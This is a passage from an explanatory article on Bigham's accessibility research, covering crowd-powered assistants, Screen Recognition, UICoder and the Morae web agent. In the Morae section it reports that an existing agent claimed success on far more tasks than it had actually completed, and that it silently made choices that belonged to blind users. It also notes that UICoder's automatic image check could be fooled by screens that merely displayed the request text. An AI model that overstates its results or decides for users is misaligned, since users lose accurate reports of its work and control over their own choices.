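In *Chorus* (2013), Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues applied the same idea to conversation. The user typed to what looked like a single assistant, but several workers were searching the web, proposing replies and voting on them. Chorus sent a reply once a majority supported it. Workers came and went, so they kept a shared list of important facts about the user, such as how much she usually spent on presents.

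Voting removed many mistakes. When a user asked about Houston, one worker recommended restaurants in Boston, but the others didn't vote for that suggestion. In tests with 12 users and 100 workers, 88 per cent of all proposed messages were on topic, compared with nearly 96 per cent of those that Chorus accepted. Workers fully answered about 93 per cent of users' questions. All 24 conversations with groups met the user's goal, while a single worker failed in 4 of 12. The average wait for a reply was 103 seconds with one worker and 50 with a group that voted.

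The conversations were still slow, averaging more than 11 minutes, while nobody needed more than five minutes to find an answer on Google. But most users said they preferred Chorus, partly because workers suggested things the users hadn't thought to look for. However, the team had written the scenarios, so it was unclear how people would use such an assistant in their own lives.

A public launch gave a better test and exposed new problems. Huang, Lasecki and colleagues reported in *Is There Anything Else I Can Help You With?* (2016) that 59 people held 320 conversations in the first month. Workers had trouble telling when a conversation was over, some users and workers were malicious, and agreement among workers was sometimes not enough.

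Chorus also made the privacy problem worse, because it kept a record of users' lives that a changing group of strangers could read. Lasecki and colleagues wrote that developers must tell users that people are involved, so that users can decide what to reveal. That advice is somewhat at odds with an interface designed to look like one assistant. For tasks such as paying bills, the team suggested software that would hide sensitive details from workers, but had not built it.

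The 2013 paper claimed that workers could reasonably earn more than the US minimum wage. In the experiments, they received three cents for an accepted message, one cent for a vote that helped get a message accepted, and 25 cents for training. A worker would need about 240 accepted messages an hour to reach the $7.25 minimum. Votes would reduce that number, but the claim still looks optimistic. A worker could also search for several minutes and earn almost nothing if the others chose a different reply. Hara and colleagues later counted similar unpaid time.

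### Evorus: automating the crowd piece by piece

Chorus was too slow and expensive for wide use. *Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018) automated small parts of the work while people continued to supervise. Chatbots proposed replies alongside the workers, one of them by reusing answers from old conversations, and another program learned to vote on replies. The alternative, training a complete replacement on Chorus's conversations, would have produced a program that was no use until it could do the whole job.

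Evorus chose which chatbot to call by multiplying two numbers. One was the chatbot's general success rate:

(accepted replies + 24.9) ÷ (user messages since it joined + 83)

The added constants gave every new chatbot a starting score of 0.3, so a few lucky early replies changed its score only slightly. A chatbot with 20 accepted replies after 50 messages would score 0.34, although its raw success rate is 0.40. The other number measured how closely the user's message resembled messages the chatbot had answered well before, so a weather chatbot would score highly on a question about rain. Evorus called both the top scorer and a random lower-ranked chatbot, because otherwise it would have no way to detect whether the others had improved.

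The basic rule for accepting a reply was:

upvotes − 0.5 × downvotes ≥ 0.4 × number of active workers

With five workers the threshold is 2, so a reply needs two upvotes, or three if someone votes against it. Huang and colleagues trained the voting program on workers' past votes and let it upvote only when it was at least 70 per cent confident. It voted only on replies that people had written, and in the deployment's first phase at least one other person had to agree.

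They set that confidence level by estimating costs. A good automatic vote saved 600 of the points that Evorus converted into workers' pay, while a bad one wasted about 889 on average. The best threshold by this calculation was 65 per cent, and the team chose a slightly stricter one. The formula includes wasted bonuses but not the harm a bad reply does to the user, and it counts lower pay for workers only as a gain.

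Eighty people held 281 conversations with Evorus in 2017. The main results in *Evorus* compare a period with automation to a later one in which people did everything. With automation, chatbots supplied 12.44 per cent of the accepted replies, people cast about 14 per cent fewer votes per message, and each message cost 14 cents instead of 21. Different people used the system in the two periods, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

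In that first phase, workers most often accepted suggestions from a chatbot that picked stock phrases at random, such as "Can you provide some more details?" They accepted 42 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 31 to 33 per cent for the chatbots that tried to find a relevant reply. Vague replies are rarely wrong, so approval was a poor measure of usefulness. When Huang and colleagues later required two human votes, the chatbot that reused old answers did best.

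They concluded that automation did not reduce quality, but the evidence is mixed. Outside raters scored the partly automated conversations slightly higher for satisfaction and comfort, but about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale for clarity and responsiveness. In a later phase, users gave automated conversations 4.5 and human ones 4.0, but only four people rated the automated ones. The chatbots' share rose to just 13.25 per cent in that phase, which had different rules and lasted about two weeks. Evorus showed that automation could fit into a working service, but not that it would steadily take over the work.

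### What replaced the workers

Huang and colleagues expected Evorus to need people for some time. ChatGPT arrived less than five years later. General AI models can now hold a conversation, answer a spoken question about a photograph and operate software by reading the screen. Speech recognition can caption live speech on an ordinary phone. Developers achieved this by training large general models and refining them with human feedback, rather than by automating a crowd one component at a time.

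That last step resembles the work of Evorus's crowd, who compared possible replies and cast votes that software could learn from. Companies still pay some of the people who provide this feedback by the task, so the questions about unpaid time and low wages apply to them too. Users no longer have to send a photograph of a medicine bottle to a stranger on Mechanical Turk, but it still goes to a company's servers unless the model runs on the phone.

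## What can machine learning do for disabled users, in his research and in his view?

Bigham's crowd workers described a blind person's surroundings. At Apple, he turned to the problem of apps with missing accessibility metadata, the labels and structure that VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, normally reads aloud. When a developer leaves these out, the user may never learn that a control is there.

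In *Screen Recognition*, Zhang, de Greef and colleagues (2021) compared what people could see on iPhone screens with what the apps made available to VoiceOver. On 59 per cent of screens, at least one visible element was unavailable to VoiceOver, and 94 per cent of apps had at least one such screen. Some of those elements were probably decorative. Only 4 per cent of screens made nothing available to VoiceOver, so blind users more often encountered partly inaccessible screens than completely inaccessible ones.

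Bigham and his eleven co-authors set out to rebuild the missing metadata from the picture on the screen, because developers usually focus most on an app's appearance.

### From pixels to speech

Ten workers collected screens from popular free iPhone apps. Forty more drew a box around every visible element and marked its type, such as text, icon, slider or toggle. This produced 77,637 usable screens from 4,068 apps, and the team used most of them to train a model that draws and labels the boxes itself. One well-known design took more than a second per screen, so they chose a smaller one that took about a hundredth of a second. It runs on the phone, so VoiceOver can read out someone's bank balance without sending a picture of the screen to a server.

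A shopping app with no metadata might show a photograph of a lamp with its name and price underneath, a heart icon for saving it, and a row of tabs along the bottom. The model draws boxes around these elements, but it may miss the price or box the heart twice, once as an icon and once as a picture. Apple's text-recognition software adds words the model missed, and a clean-up step removes the duplicate. Other software describes the photograph in a sentence and names the heart if hearts are among the 38 kinds of icon it can recognise.

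Next the system works out what the user can do. It identifies the selected tab by its different colour. A separate model predicts whether the heart is a button. The team tuned it to avoid wrongly marking icons as clickable, because a "button" that does nothing is confusing, while a user may still try an icon that VoiceOver has not announced as a button. At the chosen setting, 90 per cent of the icons that the model marked as clickable were clickable, and it found 74 per cent of all clickable icons.

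The user would still have to swipe through the photograph, the name, the price, and the icon and word of every tab. Screen Recognition therefore groups a photograph with text close beneath it, and a tab's icon with its word. On 300 test screens, grouping cut the average number of stops from about 22 to 12. To order the groups, the software divides the screen wherever a horizontal line could cross it without touching anything. It does the same with vertical lines inside each strip, and repeats until it can divide no further, so that VoiceOver reads the lamp before the tabs.

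Three blind quality-assurance engineers and two accessibility engineers at Apple tried new versions for five months and helped design these refinements. Without them, even a model that drew accurate boxes would have left users with a long, badly ordered list.

### How well it worked

Average precision, the usual score for this kind of model, combines how many elements of one type the model finds with how many of its finds are correct. The mean over 13 types was 71.3 per cent, on 5,002 screens from apps not in the training data. This mean counts rare and common types equally, and weighting each type by how often it appears raises it to 82.7 per cent. The model scored 87.5 per cent on text but only 27.4 per cent on ticked checkboxes, which it often mistook for icons. A shopper who hears a form read aloud may therefore not know whether she has agreed to marketing emails.

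Nine experienced VoiceOver users, four of them Apple quality-assurance engineers, tried Screen Recognition, mostly on apps they had found hard to use. On a scale from 1 (unusable) to 5, they rated the apps 2.08 on average with ordinary VoiceOver and 3.73 with Screen Recognition. They knew the researchers had built it, and they always tried it second, so politeness or practice may explain some of the gain. Neither explains how one participant got a high score in a game that had been inaccessible with VoiceOver. The participant called it "the first mainstream game I've ever been able to play" on an iPhone apart from one quiz.

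Other problems came from things a picture doesn't show. One participant could finally read the text in a book app but couldn't turn the page, because the app relied on a swipe that nothing on the screen indicated. VoiceOver announced a control as "down arrow" without saying that it moved an item down a list. Screen Recognition also made one well-designed social media app slower to use, because it read all the details, such as the number of likes, that the developers had set VoiceOver to skip. Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers who understand their own content still create the best access.

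Apple released Screen Recognition in September 2020 (Aupperlee, 2021, *CMU, Apple Team Improves iOS App Accessibility*). Preece reviewed it for the American Foundation for the Blind in 2024 (*Apple's VoiceOver Screen Recognition*) and found that it worked for apps with plenty of text or certain layouts but could still be impractical for many others. It might announce a gear icon as a button without saying that the button opened the settings. It sometimes merged separate elements, which Preece often fixed by turning VoiceOver off and on again. Some inaccessible apps also switched off VoiceOver's usual gestures, so users had to change another setting before Screen Recognition could help.

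### Training a model to write interfaces

Screen Recognition turns a picture of an interface into a description. In *UICoder*, Wu, Schoop and colleagues (2024), again including Bigham, trained a language model to do the reverse and turn a description into a working interface for Apple devices. The model they started with had been trained on almost no code in Swift, Apple's programming language, and only 3 per cent of its programs compiled into something a computer could run.

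The team had the model write many programs and threw away those that didn't compile. A second model, trained to match images with text, scored how well a screenshot of each remaining program fitted the description. The team removed near-duplicates, trained the language model on the best programs and repeated the process. At first only 0.4 per cent of the model's output was good enough to keep. After five rounds and nearly a million programs, 82 per cent of the best version's programs compiled, about the same as for GPT-4 in 2023, though human raters preferred GPT-4's screens.

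Both automatic checks had weaknesses. The image model sometimes gave a high score to a screen that just displayed the words of the request, so the team also compared each screen with a real example. The compiler check favored short, simple programs because they contain fewer mistakes. Neither check tested whether a blind person could use the result. Wu and colleagues list "inaccessible controls" among the remaining faults, and their human raters looked only at screenshots. It is odd that the team did not test the screens with VoiceOver, since they had already worked on Screen Recognition.

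### Agents that stop to ask

An AI agent can operate a website from a written request, which could save a blind person from slowly going through every link and button. For *Morae* (2025), Peng, Li and colleagues, with Bigham as third author, first gave an existing agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 of their 576 feasible requests, but it had completed only 189 of those correctly. It plainly failed at 113, and in the other 182 the request left a choice open and the agent made it without asking. When one participant wanted the cheapest sparkling water, for example, it chose a bottle without mentioning that other flavours cost the same. Interviews showed that in 95 per cent of such cases the participants hadn't realised they had a choice.

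Disability advocates have long objected to help that takes over. AccessComputing's *Disability Community Has Long Wrestled with 'Helpful' Technologies* gives the example of people who put spikes on their wheelchair handles to stop strangers from pushing them.

Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues built, pauses at these choices. At each step its language model writes questions about what might be unclear, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers them from the web page. If nothing important is unclear, Morae carries on. If something is, Morae makes sure it has enough detail for an informed choice before it asks the user, because a question about flavours is no use until the search results have loaded. To ask, it builds a small form that a screen reader can read, then waits for the user's choice and continues.

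The team compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. Morae succeeded on 55.2 per cent and Operator on 53.1 per cent. Morae was better when the user had a choice to make (65.6 per cent compared with 50.8) and worse when there was none (44.8 compared with 55.5). About four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early.

On these figures, Morae beats Operator only if more than about 42 per cent of a person's tasks involve a choice. In the field study, the known share was 32 per cent, but the true share may have been higher because nobody checked the requests the agent left unfinished. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that Morae would succeed more often in daily use.

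Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried both agents, and all of them preferred Morae. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and more of their choices with Morae matched what they wanted. They also took longer with Morae, 129 seconds compared with 87. But Operator showed its work as images streamed from a remote browser, which screen readers can't read, so Morae's pauses don't fully explain the results.

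One participant was happy to let an agent keep running but thought others would want more pauses. *Morae* proposes a threshold for pausing that adapts to the user and the task, so that a payment triggers a pause more readily than scrolling does. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) tested a related agent that asks for help only when it predicts that the user would want to step in. In a preliminary study, users rated this agent 36.8 per cent higher than an earlier version that let them intervene at any step.

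Agents have improved a great deal since the *Morae* tests, so its success rates are out of date. Its main point still holds, because even a flawless agent can't know which flavour a user wants if she hasn't told it. Users also need a way to check what an agent has done. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that an agent "may change information that the user cannot easily verify", and tests whether agents' explanations match what is on the screen.

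### Accessibility as a preview

Bigham described a similar pattern in the abstract for his February 2026 talk at Virginia Tech, "Revisiting 8 Grand Challenges in Accessibility in the Age of AI". He planned to assess how far AI had solved problems he had worked on for years, and to consider the new problems that result. The sparkling water is a small example of a new problem, because the agent that could operate the shop also chose the drink.

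According to his biography for the talk, which Virginia Tech published, he sees accessibility as "a window into the future" because disabled people are often AI's earliest adopters. VizWiz supports this view, since sighted people now ask chatbots about photographs much as its blind users asked the crowd. Apple's *Accessibility Features* describes an iPhone button for asking about whatever the camera is pointing at.

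The general claim is harder to test. In Pondering AI's *Confronting Ableism with Maitreya Shah*, Shah describes it as something people often say about disabled people and technology. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Executive Summary* reports a survey of 1,070 AI users with disabilities and 665 without, but a survey of people who already use AI can't show which group is more likely to start using it. People also remember the assistive inventions that spread to everyone and forget those that didn't, so accessibility seems to predict the future better than it does.

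Bigham has also argued that access has to be part of the operating system. Fleizach and Bigham (2024), in *System-class Accessibility*, use VoiceOver as their example, which Chris Fleizach led on the iPhone. They divide the work into three parts:

- other ways to put information in and get it out, such as gestures, speech and braille
- programming interfaces through which apps describe their contents
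- services, such as VoiceOver, that connect the two

When a user touches the screen, VoiceOver has 0.4 seconds to find the app, get its description of what is at that spot and begin speaking. Apple's standard buttons and lists come with basic metadata, so a developer who uses them provides some access without extra work. Most of the access comes from this ordinary engineering. Machine learning is the backup, which VoiceOver uses through Screen Recognition when an app doesn't provide the descriptions.

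### A technical problem or a question of values?

Bigham's abstract opens by calling accessibility a source of "deep technical challenges". *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, ends on the opposite note: "Accessible AI is ultimately a question of values, not technology." (Ableism is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people.)

Some accessibility barriers are mainly technical, and others are largely about values. In 2010, good intentions alone could not have produced a program that could describe any photograph. But a developer can often label a button in a minute, and many don't because they have never thought about it or have other priorities. Screen Recognition is a difficult technical solution to this second kind of barrier.

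The column also argues that AI systems learn from data in which disabled people are scarce or misrepresented. For example, if an activity tracker doesn't count wheelchair movement as exercise, any system trained on its records will learn the same error. It also predicts that AI-generated apps will be inaccessible, because accessible apps are rare. UICoder's faulty controls fit that prediction, but the cause may be different, since UICoder learned mostly from programs it generated itself.

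Its objection about checking applies to image description. A sighted person can compare a description with the photograph, but a blind person usually has to trust it, find someone who can see, or ask the same AI again, which may only repeat the mistake. These tools are clearly useful. Preece wrote in 2024 that image recognition had gone from a novelty to something "incredibly valuable" in many real situations. In *The AI Quagmire* (2026), the American Foundation for the Blind also finds AI promising for turning pictures into text, but warns that researchers have not fully explored its problems with accuracy, bias and privacy.

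Researchers now study how people cope with the errors. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, cites VizWiz alongside newer research on how blind people verify and contest AI output. VizWiz users could at least compare answers from several people.

The column's main remedy is to change who builds, regulates and deploys AI. Apple's blind engineers shaped how Screen Recognition groups and orders the items on a screen, and Morae grew out of complaints from blind users. Both are better than testing a finished product on disabled people. But the column's remedy goes further and includes putting disabled people in leadership, where they could decide what gets built.

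### Does repair let developers off?

If a phone can interpret an unlabelled app, the app's developer has one less reason to label it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach could look "reactive", since it accepts that developers put visual design first. They hoped that automating the basics would free people to work on better access. Although an agent can work around bad interfaces, Bigham and his co-authors "strongly encourage developers" in *Morae* to make interfaces accessible and pleasant to use, but encouragement alone has a poor record.

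Developers neglected accessibility long before AI could fix the resulting problems. An earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite found basic problems in all of the 100 most-downloaded Android apps. Smashing Magazine's *Why Accessibility Is An Operational Capability, Not A Feature* (2026) reports that an annual scan of a million home pages found detectable failures on 95.9 per cent of them, with an average of 56.1 errors per page. Pages had over 20 per cent more elements than a year earlier, probably because AI has made them quicker to build. Screen Recognition can't have caused these failures, because it is an iPhone feature that users have to turn on. For now, AI probably does more harm by helping people build faulty interfaces than by giving them an excuse for the faults.

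That could change if repair became good enough for a company to argue to a court or regulator that its unlabelled app was accessible. Screen Recognition is far from good enough for that, since it can miss a ticked box.

AI agents may push developers to make their interfaces more accessible. Fleizach and Bigham point out that agents and automated tests increasingly use the same accessibility services as VoiceOver. One *Morae* participant said that an interface built for screen-reader users is probably easier for AI to navigate too. A shop that wants agents to buy from it therefore has a commercial reason to label its buttons, at least until agents can read the screen as well as a sighted person.

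The best answer to the incentive problem is to put the model into the tools that developers use to build apps, as Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2021. It could find missing labels and propose new ones before release. A developer who knows that the down arrow moves an item down a list could then correct the label once for all users, so that each user's phone would not have to infer it.
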